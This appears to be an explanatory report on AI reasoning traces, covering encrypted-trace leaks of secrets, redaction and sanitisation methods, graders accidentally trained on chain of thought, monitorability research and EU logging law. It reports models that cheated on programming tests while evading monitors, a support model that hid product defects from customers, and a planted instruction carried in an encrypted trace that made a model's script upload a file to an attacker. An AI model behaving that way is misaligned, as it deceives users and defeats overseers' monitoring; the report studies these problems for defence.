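Here a is the chance that a single run would contain the rule under the first explanation, and b is the chance under the second. If a real instruction would appear in 60% of traces, and a one-off invention would appear with the same wording in 5%, then a/b is 12, and three matching runs favour the real instruction by 12³, or 1,728 to 1.

But if a habit from training would produce the same wording in 50% of traces, the same three runs favour the prompt over the habit by only 1.2³, or about 1.7 to 1. Repetition is therefore strong evidence against a one-off invention but weak evidence about whether a stable rule comes from the prompt or the weights. A false rule can also be stable if training has made the model likely to invent the same one every time.

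Changing the prompt can help show whether a rule in a trace came from training or from hidden instructions. Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer controls everything the model reads, so if a rule appears in the trace but not in the prompt, the model either learned it in training or invented it. With a closed model, a tester can compare the company's app with its programming interface, where customers write their own system prompts. If the rule appears only in the app, the app's prompt is the likely source, although the company may add hidden text in both places. Timing can also help, because a company can change a prompt in minutes, whereas a learned habit normally lasts until the company updates the model.

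A developer's admission is strong evidence when it is embarrassing, as xAI's was. A denial is weaker evidence, because the company may have reasons to deny a real instruction, and its spokesperson may not know about a change that a colleague made without telling anyone. On its own, TechCrunch's single reproduction would have justified asking xAI about the instruction, but not reporting it as fact.

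### Disclosure and confidentiality

The case for disclosure is strongest when an instruction secretly changes what the public learns about powerful people. Grok's instruction concerned the company's owner and the president of the United States, and an ordinary answer gave users no reason to suspect it. The trace helped them notice, and the company reversed the instruction. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* connected the episode to long-running questions about whether Musk or his deputies had interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons.

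Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A system prompt may explain how the company detects abuse, and revealing it would help people evade detection. Training data has commercial value, and Barbero and colleagues showed how much of that value can leak. They had a small reasoning model generate 100,000 maths examples, filtered them, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of them. The copy performed about as well on four maths benchmarks as the model trained on the original data. They used open models, where the user controls the prompt format, and say that the attack wouldn't immediately work on closed ones.

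These interests conflict less than they seem to, because the public mostly needs to know the rules and companies mostly need to protect the secrets. A company could publish its assistant's instruction on how to treat news sources but withhold the details of its fraud checks. Passwords and other people's records shouldn't be in the system prompt at all. Sam and colleagues recommend that software outside the model check passwords and control access to sensitive data, and Otroshi Shahreza concludes that a system prompt alone can't keep information confidential.

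Traces are a poor substitute for publishing the rules. They reveal an instruction only to users who happen to ask the right question, and they can lead people to accuse a company of having a rule it never wrote. Publishing the prompt deals with both problems, if it is the one the company actually uses. The company would have to describe separately any rules the model learned in training.

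## Does hiding the trace keep its contents safe?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return summaries and encrypted traces instead of raw traces. The encryption is meant to stop competitors from reading the traces, but it also stops the customers whose private data may be in them. In 2026, researchers found passwords and other secrets in encrypted traces that developers had put online without being able to read them.

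### Why the companies hide raw traces

Competitors can use a company's traces to train their own models, a practice called *distillation*. Traces help because the new model can imitate the steps from question to answer instead of having to work them out itself. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by another team in which a small Qwen model learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The Qwen model solved 68.4% of a set of maths problems after training on answers alone, and 76.0% after training that included traces. Another model had reconstructed those traces from the answers and summaries, without the originals. Hiding the raw trace may therefore make copying less effective, but it doesn't prevent it.

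According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic also wants to stop them for safety reasons, because a copied model can gain new capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as help with cyberattacks.

Harmful content is another reason to hide the trace. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but training them to keep it out of the trace too could remove the evidence that monitors rely on, as Baker and colleagues found with cheating. Hiding the trace lets developers leave it out of this training without exposing users to its contents. When OpenAI hid o1's traces in 2024, it said that it didn't want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, it later gave safety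 as the reason for showing only summaries of o3 and o4-mini's reasoning.

In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about how thieves steal certain cars, but its answer contained only security advice for manufacturers. They wrote the prompt to produce this difference, so the example doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

Privacy seems to have mattered less in the original decision. OpenAI didn't mention it in 2024, although hiding a trace can keep other people's records from the user. Encryption can also protect the user's own details if a stranger obtains the conversation, and Anthropic now gives this as one reason for limiting who can use an encrypted trace.

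### What customers get instead

The three companies have similar arrangements, according to OpenAI's current guide for programmers, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's Japanese-language guide, *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking").

| Company | Summary | Encrypted trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only on request; the customer may have to verify its organisation first | Sent by default when OpenAI doesn't store the conversation |
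| Anthropic | Off by default on newer models; a different model writes it | Sent with every trace |
| Google | Optional, and sometimes empty | Sent with every reasoning step |

Anthropic has become stricter about revealing reasoning traces. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full traces of Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. Some newer models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

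Google's *Thought Signatures* gives an example of when an encrypted trace has to be sent back to the model. A user asks an assistant to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. The model reasons about the request and outputs a call to look up the flight's status. The customer's software runs the lookup and sends the result back in a new request. If the provider hasn't stored the model's earlier reasoning, the software has to include the encrypted trace in that request too.

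In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains that encryption lets the customer's software carry the reasoning without being able to read it. If anyone alters the encrypted text, the provider rejects it.

OpenAI uses this arrangement for customers who have asked it not to retain their data. A company that made this request for privacy may therefore end up with encrypted traces in its own logs, next to the rest of the conversation.

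### How accurate the summaries are

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the trace. Outsiders normally can't check this, but Panfilov and colleagues got around the encryption and recovered traces from all three companies' models. According to their blog post about the study, the recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries.

Summaries shorten the trace, and the researchers found many that also misrepresented it. In one summary, Claude Opus 4.8 appears to solve a competition problem about a pentagon step by step, applying the law of cosines, finding two right triangles and setting up coordinates. In the recovered trace, the model begins by remarking that this is a known problem and immediately gives the correct answer, 60. It then alternates between calculating and trying to remember the solution, and attributes the problem to the wrong year's competition.

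Someone who read only the summary would think the model had worked out the answer, when it may have remembered it. That matters to anyone using the problem to measure mathematical ability.

A fluent summary can also hide how hard the raw trace is to read. One recovered GPT-5 trace was mostly clipped, ungrammatical fragments, and the researchers found such text more often in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. A customer who saw only the summary wouldn't know that a monitor might struggle to read the original.

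These examples show that summaries can mislead, but not how often, because the researchers noticed them while studying something else and didn't report a rate. Summaries also don't reliably protect secrets. Sam and colleagues found that Gemini's summaries often contained the password the model was refusing to reveal.

### Secrets in published logs

Developers sometimes publish a full record of an *agent* session, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. They may want others to reproduce a result or continue the work. If they publish the record unedited, it will include the encrypted traces.

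Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data. They recovered 315,320 traces and had a language model search them for private information. It found at least one sensitive item in 328 sessions, or 4.9%. Only 0.3% of individual traces contained any, but the rate per session was higher because each session had 47 traces on average.

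Some of the sessions came from benchmarks that give the model an invented person's passport and payment details. The researchers therefore counted items from genuine user sessions separately and found 704, including these:

| Item | Number found |
|---|---|
| Names | 130 |
| API keys | 62 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
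| IP addresses | 6 |

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to an online service. Anyone who copies a working key may be able to use the service at the customer's expense or read the customer's data.

Of the 704 items, 640 appeared at least partly in the visible chat, where anyone could read them without decoding anything. The other 64 are the best evidence that a hidden trace adds a risk of its own, because someone checking the visible chat could not have found any part of them.

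Panfilov and colleagues suggest two explanations for the 64 items. Users may have deleted the secrets from the visible text before publishing their sessions, or the model may have added them from its memory. Errors in recovering the text could also account for some of the items.

### How a clean-up can create another copy

Secrets often entered the trace when a user asked the agent to anonymise or clean up the session. The model reread the history and wrote down the values it had to remove. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex was preparing a code repository for GitHub and listed the API keys it needed to remove in its trace.

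Suppose a developer pastes a database password into a long conversation, then asks the agent to remove all secrets before she publishes it. The model repeats the password in its trace while planning to replace it with a placeholder, then replaces it everywhere in the visible text. The newest encrypted trace now contains another copy of the password. Most of the leaks in *Leaky Thoughts* came from the same plain recollection, but here the user had asked for the secret to be removed.

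She has no practical way to find that copy. If she searches the file for the password, she gets no results, because encryption has turned the trace into characters that look random. Automated tools that scan files for secrets fail for the same reason. Even if she suspects the password is there, she can't delete it alone, because she has to keep or remove the whole encrypted block.

If the trace had been readable, she could have found the password and replaced it like any other text. Encryption protects the contents from a casual reader, but it also prevents the person responsible for the secret from checking whether the trace contains it.

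In its technical documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic now tells developers who remove a secret from a conversation's history to also remove every encrypted trace after the secret first appears. In the example, the developer could keep the traces from before the fifth message, because the model wrote them before it saw the password.

The rule depends on knowing where the secret first appeared. If it came from the model's memory, the visible text may not show that, so deleting all the encrypted traces before publishing a session is safer.

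### How far the study's results go

The researchers searched only part of what developers had published and included only sessions that still had their encrypted traces, so the 4.9% figure isn't an estimate for agent sessions in general. They expect private logs to contain more secrets, because companies use agents for sensitive work that they would never put online. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine private logs, which fewer people can access.

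The researchers also had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. They did this for traces that each model generated on 120 programming problems. The median ratio was 1.00, and 82% to 89% of the recovered traces, depending on the provider, were within 5% of the reported length.

Recovered text of the right length can still contain mistakes, and one wrong character makes an API key useless. The 640 items that also appeared in the visible chat are better evidence than length that the recovery usually worked, but the 64 that appeared nowhere else are harder to confirm.

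The results describe the companies' systems in early July 2026. Matthew Green reported a related weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic before he published his post in May. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce his results, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications. He thought Anthropic's response was reasonable because he hadn't found a reliable way to read the traces, but he urged both companies to tighten their encryption.

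Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the model providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face before publishing them in August. All the model providers acknowledged the report. The attacks no longer worked when the researchers tried them again. The researchers say they deleted the secrets they had recovered.

A fix can't undo earlier decoding, so Panfilov and colleagues advise users to treat sensitive information in a published trace as already exposed. A developer can replace a password or an API key, but someone whose name and home address were in the trace can't do much about it.

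In October, after the August fixes, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found another flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning traces.

### What the companies have changed since August

Anthropic and OpenAI now check where an encrypted trace came from before they let a model use it. Anthropic checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the trace. If they have changed, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to let the model answer without the trace. On some models, a trace also works only in the account that created it or a linked one.

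| Claude models | Who is subject to the conversation check | Trace tied to an account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All customers | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. An account usually covers a whole organisation, so tying a trace to an account protects a leaked transcript from outsiders but not from colleagues who share the account.

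OpenAI removes an encrypted trace if it comes from another organisation. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes traces if the customer's software gives a different identifier for the end user or if someone has edited the earlier conversation. The end-user check has no effect if the software never sends an identifier, so keeping one customer's users separate from each other depends partly on the customer.

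OpenAI describes these checks as a safeguard against distillation. Anthropic gives the same main reason, but adds that tying traces to accounts helps protect private information in shared or leaked transcripts. The checks should make it harder for a stranger who downloads a published session to exploit its encrypted traces, but the person publishing the session still can't see what those traces contain.

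### Storage, binding and deletion

Panfilov and colleagues recommended tying each encrypted trace to its user and conversation. But software often edits a conversation for good reasons, such as shortening a long history to save space or giving the model different tools partway through, and a strict check can't distinguish these edits from tampering. Anthropic warns that leaving out the affected traces can make the model generate significantly more tokens, which costs the customer money.

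Another proposal is for the provider to store the trace and give the customer only a random identifier, which would reveal nothing about the reasoning if published. OpenAI already lets customers continue a stored conversation this way. This doesn't suit customers who don't want the provider to keep their data, and it requires more storage and a more complicated system. A provider could instead delete each trace once the model has answered, as some Qwen models allow, but the model would then lose its earlier reasoning.

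Even if providers don't change their systems, users can remove the encrypted traces before publishing a session in which the agent saw private information. Human readers lose nothing, since they couldn't read the traces.

Without the trace, someone who resumes the session loses the model's earlier reasoning but may be safer. Panfilov and colleagues showed that an encrypted trace could carry a hidden instruction from one person's session into another's. In their test, a user asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, and the model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to an attacker's server. The visible conversation contained no sign of the instruction.

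Even a well-protected trace is only partly hidden, because the provider has to decrypt it whenever the model uses it. Panfilov and colleagues call such traces "semi-hidden" and warn users never to treat them as confidential storage. Encryption also doesn't hide how long the model reasoned. Matthew Green showed in a test with a small made-up secret that the length of the reasoning could reveal the secret, even though he couldn't read the trace.

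Panfilov and colleagues leave open whether companies should encrypt traces at all. Readable traces would let customers find their own secrets and let many more people look for misbehaviour, but they would expose harmful content and give competitors better training data. They raise the option of no longer encrypting the traces of older models, which would probably be less valuable to competitors.

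## Can traces be cleaned without making them less informative?

A company can remove private details from a trace after the model has written it, or it can get the model to leave them out. The first approach produces a cleaned copy, and the company can keep the original for its monitor. With the second, no fuller version exists, so the monitor can't see whatever the model has learned to omit.

### Removing details afterwards

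A *gatekeeper* is software that checks text for sensitive details before anyone else reads it. Ahrend and colleagues tested five gatekeepers on the output of six models. One searched for patterns, such as the "@" in an email address, and another was a simple classifier based on word counts. The third, GLiNER2, is a small model built to find names and similar items in text. The last two were general language models, o4-mini and Claude Opus, prompted to judge the text.

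GLiNER2 works in three steps.

1. The software gives it labels for what to look for, such as "person" and "full name".
2. It marks each stretch of text that seems to fit a label, with a confidence score.
3. If any score passes a fixed threshold, the gatekeeper treats the text as a leak, and the operator can mask the details or withhold the text.

Missing a credit card number does more harm than missing a job title, so the researchers gave each type of detail a weight w: 1 for names and job titles, 3 for details such as phone numbers, and 9 for credit card and social security numbers. F1 is a standard score that combines the share of leaks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The weighted version is:

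weighted F1 = sum of (w × F1 for each type) / sum of w

| Gatekeeper | Share of leaks caught | Weighted F1 | Sensitive tokens left, as a share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41% | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 32% | 0.31 | 1.2% |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini | 49% | 0.68 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus | 85% | 0.74 | 0.2% |

Claude Opus detected the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at detecting the most sensitive ones. The scores also depended on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus had a weighted F1 above 0.99 on output from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on output from DeepSeek-R1, where no gatekeeper scored above 0.64. A company would therefore have to test a gatekeeper on its own model's traces.

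Models also varied widely in how much material there was to clean. The figures below show how often each model repeated a private detail when asked for it directly and when asked to reason step by step first.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37% | 77% |
| Claude Opus | 46% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 94% |
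| Mixtral 8×22B | 92% | 99% |

Limiting reasoning length doesn't reliably reduce these leaks. In most of the models tested, leakage rose as soon as any reasoning was allowed and then levelled off. Only o3 leaked steadily more as its limit increased from 138 to 1,035 tokens, partly because the lower limits cut its responses short.

Redaction can also remove information a monitor needs. If an assistant emails a client's file and the gatekeeper replaces every address with "[EMAIL]", the trace no longer shows whether the file went to the client or to a stranger. Numbered placeholders, such as "[EMAIL 1]" and "[EMAIL 2]", would preserve the difference. Crude patterns can also remove harmless text. Ahrend and colleagues describe their pattern for phone numbers as a plus sign, which taken literally would also match a line of arithmetic. They measured which details remained exposed but did not measure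 how useful the redacted traces were to a monitor.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (ICML 2026) compares two ways of getting a model to write more private traces. One is a long system prompt that tells the model to replace personal details with placeholders and reason only with those. The other is fine-tuning, or further training, on 350 examples whose traces reach an answer without repeating protected details. In one example, a user asks for a patient's home address and insurance number. The trace includes the reasoning that both are protected and that the model should refuse, but it doesn't include the address or the number. It is still informative because the reason for refusing doesn't depend on what they are.

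The researchers measured the share of each trace's tokens that repeated personal details, and had GPT-4o-mini score the trace's privacy from 0 to 100.

| Model | Personal details: before | With prompt | Fine-tuned | Privacy score: before | With prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 93 | 99 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% | 60 | 80 | 83 |
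| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 67 | 80 | 92 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 85 | 99 | 90 |

A fifth model, QwQ-32B, isn't in the table because its reported drop in leakage after fine-tuning is larger than the leakage it started with.

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* concludes that stronger models can suppress leaks through prompting alone, while weaker ones need fine-tuning. The privacy scores fit this conclusion, but by the leak counts, fine-tuning worked better than prompting for all four models. GPT-OSS even leaked slightly more with the prompt than without it, although its privacy score rose. The counts have flaws too, because the software missed some details and the same leak has less weight in a longer trace.

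Usefulness fell by at most 3.3 points out of 100. But some of the test questions required private information, such as a medical history needed for a diagnosis. The long prompt instructs the model never to think about such information, but a prompt can't guarantee that it won't. The history is still in the context, and the network can use it without writing it down. If it does, the trace is more private but no longer contains the real reason for the answer. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the trace supported the answer, and a plausible substitute reason could pass that check.

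### Steering the network

Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, changed the network's internal activity instead of its training. They ran each model on some of the assistant scenarios from *Leaky Thoughts* and sorted the results by whether the trace leaked. For each group, they averaged the network's activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that points towards leaking:

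v = (average for leaking traces − average for clean traces) / length of that difference

When the model is in use, software pushes the activity h the other way:

h′ = h − λv

The strength of the push, λ, comes from trials on a separate set of scenarios. (The paper writes the formula with a plus sign, so λ would have to be negative there.)

Steering reduced the share of leaking traces from 72.7% to 59.5% for QwQ-32B and from 38.5% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The usefulness of the answers rose slightly for QwQ, from 0.81 to 0.84, and fell for Llama, from 0.76 to 0.71. For a third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of leaking traces fell from 7.7% to 5.3%, but its answers scored only about 0.11 for usefulness, so it may have leaked little because it could barely do the task.

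The direction v captures every average difference between the two groups, not only the leaks. If leaking traces also tended to discuss the user's situation in more detail, steering might suppress that discussion too, and neither of the study's measures would detect the change. It's also unclear how the method prevents a leak hundreds of words into a trace. Batra and colleagues edit the activity only at the last token of the prompt in the final layer. If the edit comes after that layer's attention step, it can directly affect only the first token of the trace, and later tokens change only because the model continues from a different first token.

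### Graders that saw traces by accident

Fine-tuning on private traces puts training pressure on the trace. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* proposes going further by using reinforcement learning to penalise leaks in the trace. A model could avoid this penalty by using a private detail without mentioning it, just as a model could avoid OpenAI's penalty on traces that mentioned cheating by cheating without mentioning it.

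OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they avoid this kind of pressure. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's trace. In March 2026, OpenAI described an "ongoing commitment" not to optimise the traces of its most advanced reasoning models directly. Both companies later disclosed that some of their graders had received traces anyway.

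In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the trace in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a few science and maths environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

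According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier error of this kind had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also seen Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test that asks a model to complete a hidden side task, the success rate in runs with long traces rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The comparison can't show whether the error caused the increase, because Mythos Preview differed from earlier models in many other ways, and Opus 4.6 had the same error.

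Redwood Research suggests testing for such errors by changing the trace in a sample of training runs, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. It also thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is about 1%.

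OpenAI found its own errors with a system it built to scan training runs for them. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's account, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that monitorability hadn't clearly suffered because seeing the trace had no clear effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

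These checks could miss a rare but important change. Suppose that 0.1% of the affected traces mention a goal the developers would want to know about, and the grader marks down only those runs. They would make up 0.015 × 0.001 of all runs, or 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be an error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

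### Rewards that depend only on the answer

Rewarding a model for its answers can leave its traces uninformative, even if no grader ever sees them. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on three tasks. Both models in a pair got the same prompts, but one was rewarded for doing what the prompt asked and the other for something else.

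- Write a response within a word limit. The flawed reward favoured responses that exceeded it.
- Compare two responses that people had rated equally good. The flawed reward favoured whichever one came from a Gemini model.
- Solve a programming problem. The flawed reward favoured solutions that passed some tests but failed others.

The models trained on flawed rewards did the wrong thing in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the other models. A monitor that read the prompt and the trace, but not the output, caught only 18% of these cases. In the word-limit task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In some programming runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

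The title's "degrades" is a little strong, because the main comparison shows that these traces were uninformative, not that they had once been informative about the same behaviour. A monitor that could see the output would also catch a broken word limit by counting words. But a model trained with a faulty reward didn't have to mention what the reward favoured, and usually didn't. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the prompt and the reward no longer conflicted, didn't solve the problem.

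Yan and Hewitt then trained models to state what the reward favoured. They gave a language model examples of outputs and their rewards from the first training run, and asked for eight descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then trained a fresh model with this description in the prompt for half of its attempts. They updated the model as though the description hadn't been there, so that it learned to write the same idea in its trace.

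The monitor now caught 85% of cases, although the models still did the wrong thing 79% of the time. The monitor also raised more false alarms. On the comparison task, correctly trained models wrote that they should score the responses as nearly equal regardless of quality, which the monitor flagged as suspicious.

A trace can produce the behaviour without stating the reward. The researchers gave traces from both kinds of training to models that had received neither, and let them write the output. In the word-limit task, these models exceeded the limit about as often with ordinary traces as with traces that openly stated the aim. The ordinary traces didn't mention the limit, but they listed many topics to cover, which was enough to produce a long response.

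### Rewarding informative traces

A list of topics does contain information about how long the response will be, even if a monitor fails to notice it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure this kind of information with *mutual information*. For a prompt x, a trace z and an output o, it is:

I(O; Z | X) = average of ln [p(o | x, z) / p(o | x)]

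Here p(o | x, z) is the probability of the output given the prompt and the trace, and p(o | x) is its probability given only the prompt. The formula measures how much the trace helps predict the output once the prompt is known. If the trace adds no information about the output, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is zero, so no monitor could benefit from reading the trace. A value above zero is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor also has to understand the trace.

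A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turns this measure into a reward. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for attempt i compares how probable its output is after its own trace with the average over all the traces in the group:

rᵢ = (1 / number of tokens in oᵢ) × ln [p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If all four traces contain only the words "Output code", the output has the same probability after each, so the reward is ln 1, or 0.

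The researchers capped the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrated on the others. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without this penalty, a model could earn the reward by inventing a code in which, for example, a remark about the weather meant it was about to cheat. The method doesn't need a monitor, so the model gets no feedback about how to fool one.

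They tested it on three models whose traces had become less informative in different ways. The first had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the model's remaining cheating, up from 1.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length alone produced traces about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. The new training also changed the model's behaviour, reducing cheating from 86% of cases to 27%.

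The second, a customer-support model, had been trained on documents about a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, and had learned to hide product defects from customers. The monitor caught 93.1% of the model's remaining deception, up from 39.5%. The third had learned to write shorter traces. The training recovered 56% of its lost monitorability on one set of science questions but only 24% on competition maths. The paper's claim that the training recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is therefore too strong for at least one of its tests. It's unknown whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

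Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that mutual information can also reward details unrelated to what the monitor is looking for. In one of their more specific methods, they gave a copy of the model an extra instruction to explain how it had used or rejected a hint, and trained the original model on these explanations without showing it the instruction. Monitorability generally improved, but they found a problem with the usual way of measuring it.

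As in any hint test, some answers would have matched the hint without it. Suppose 50% of answers match the hint when it is present and 20% match when it is absent. The hint then caused at least (50 − 20) / 50, or 60%, of the matches. If the monitor flags 60% of the matches, those might be exactly the ones the hint caused, and its detection rate would be 100%. But up to 40% of the matches might have happened anyway, and the monitor might have flagged all of those. Its other flags would then cover only 20% of the matches, out of the 60% the hint caused, for a detection rate of 33%.

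The usual score is based on the upper figure. In one test by Fu and colleagues, training raised that score by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower figure by 6.22. An apparent gain in monitorability may therefore not mean that the monitor is better at catching answers the hint caused.

### Which methods keep the original evidence

Redaction preserves the original evidence only if it is done on a separate copy of the trace. If the model answers after reading a redacted trace, as in the anonymising method from *Leaky Thoughts*, an investigator may need both versions to understand the answer. Prompting, fine-tuning and steering change what the model writes in the first place, so there is no original to keep.

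That loss may be acceptable if the missing details never affected the answer, but none of the studies described here measured privacy and monitorability together. The privacy studies checked for leaks and useful answers, while the main results of *Monitorability Is Trainable* include no measure of privacy. A combined test could use private details that affect the answer in only some cases, apply each cleaning method, and check both what leaks and whether a monitor can still detect when those details influenced the answer.

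There is reason to expect a conflict in that test. The mutual-information reward favours whatever helps predict the output, so it encourages a model to write down a patient's diagnosis if the diagnosis determines the advice, but not to copy an address that has no effect on the advice. Developers could in principle add a penalty for private details, which should remove the address fairly easily. But writing down the diagnosis would increase both the reward and the penalty, so the developers would have to decide which mattered more.

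## What should be logged, and who should see it?

Companies that run reasoning models have to decide which traces to store, how long to keep them and who may open them. Several people and systems may handle a trace, and how useful or risky it is varies among them.

### One hospital appointment

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage appointments. A software supplier runs the agent on a model with downloadable weights, so the supplier can read the raw trace. A heart patient writes that she can't come to her check-up on Wednesday and asks for another time.

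The prompt contains her message, the hospital's booking rules and her record. The record lists her diagnoses and other appointments, and includes a receptionist's note that she has missed two visits. The model hasn't written a trace yet, but its context already holds these private details, and it could copy any of them.

The model then writes in its trace that she sees a psychiatrist on Thursday afternoons, so it should avoid that time. A reader of the trace can see why the model avoided Thursday afternoon, which the booking alone wouldn't show. But the trace also mentions her psychiatric care in a text about a heart check-up, when "she's busy on Thursday afternoon" would have been enough.

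Next, the agent calls the calendar tool, which returns three free slots: Thursday afternoon, the following Tuesday, and a Friday three weeks away. The agent books the Friday and writes in its trace that this is the first date that suits her. The tool call records the booking, and the trace adds the agent's stated reason for it. If the agent also copies its reasoning into the booking's comment field, the heart clinic's receptionists can read about the psychiatrist.

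The supplier's software saves the prompt, trace, tool calls and results in a log. The trace lets a reader follow the agent from one call to the next. It also gives the supplier another copy of details that the hospital would normally show only to people involved in the patient's care.

A monitor reads the log. It could compare the trace with the calendar results and notice that Tuesday was free and that the agent gave no reason for skipping it. But if the monitor is also a reasoning model, it may mention the psychiatric appointment in its own trace and in any alert it sends. Suppose it raises no alert here.

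A week later, patients complain that they each received two confirmation messages, and a support engineer searches the log for the cause. The timestamps and tool calls show that the software sent the same request twice. The trace doesn't help, but the engineer sees the line about the psychiatrist while searching.

The supplier deletes the log after a set period, but by then the trace may also be in backups or in the engineer's support ticket.

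With a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the supplier's log would contain at most a summary and an encrypted trace. The hospital would depend on the model company to protect the raw trace and produce it after an incident. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for programmers let it keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them for breaking its rules. Companies revise such terms and negotiate exceptions, so a hospital has to check its own contract, including whether "outputs" covers a trace the hospital never receives.

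### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on record-keeping, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits what organisations may do with personal data. Neither the record-keeping rules nor the GDPR mentions reasoning traces, so applying them to traces requires interpretation.

The record-keeping rules cover only *high-risk* systems, a legal category based largely on what a system is for. An agent that just moves appointments may fall outside it. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude tools for managing medical appointments from the category of emergency triage. But other Commission examples treat a system as high-risk if it ranks patients in an emergency department, checks who is eligible for a preventive screening or decides who gets scarce home care first. If the hospital wanted its agent to give later slots to patients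 who miss visits, the agent would also be setting priorities for care, and the argument for calling it high-risk would be much stronger.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring it in use. *Article 19* requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a matching duty for the organisation that uses the system, in this case the hospital. The hospital would also have to tell patients that it uses the system if the system makes or assists decisions about them.

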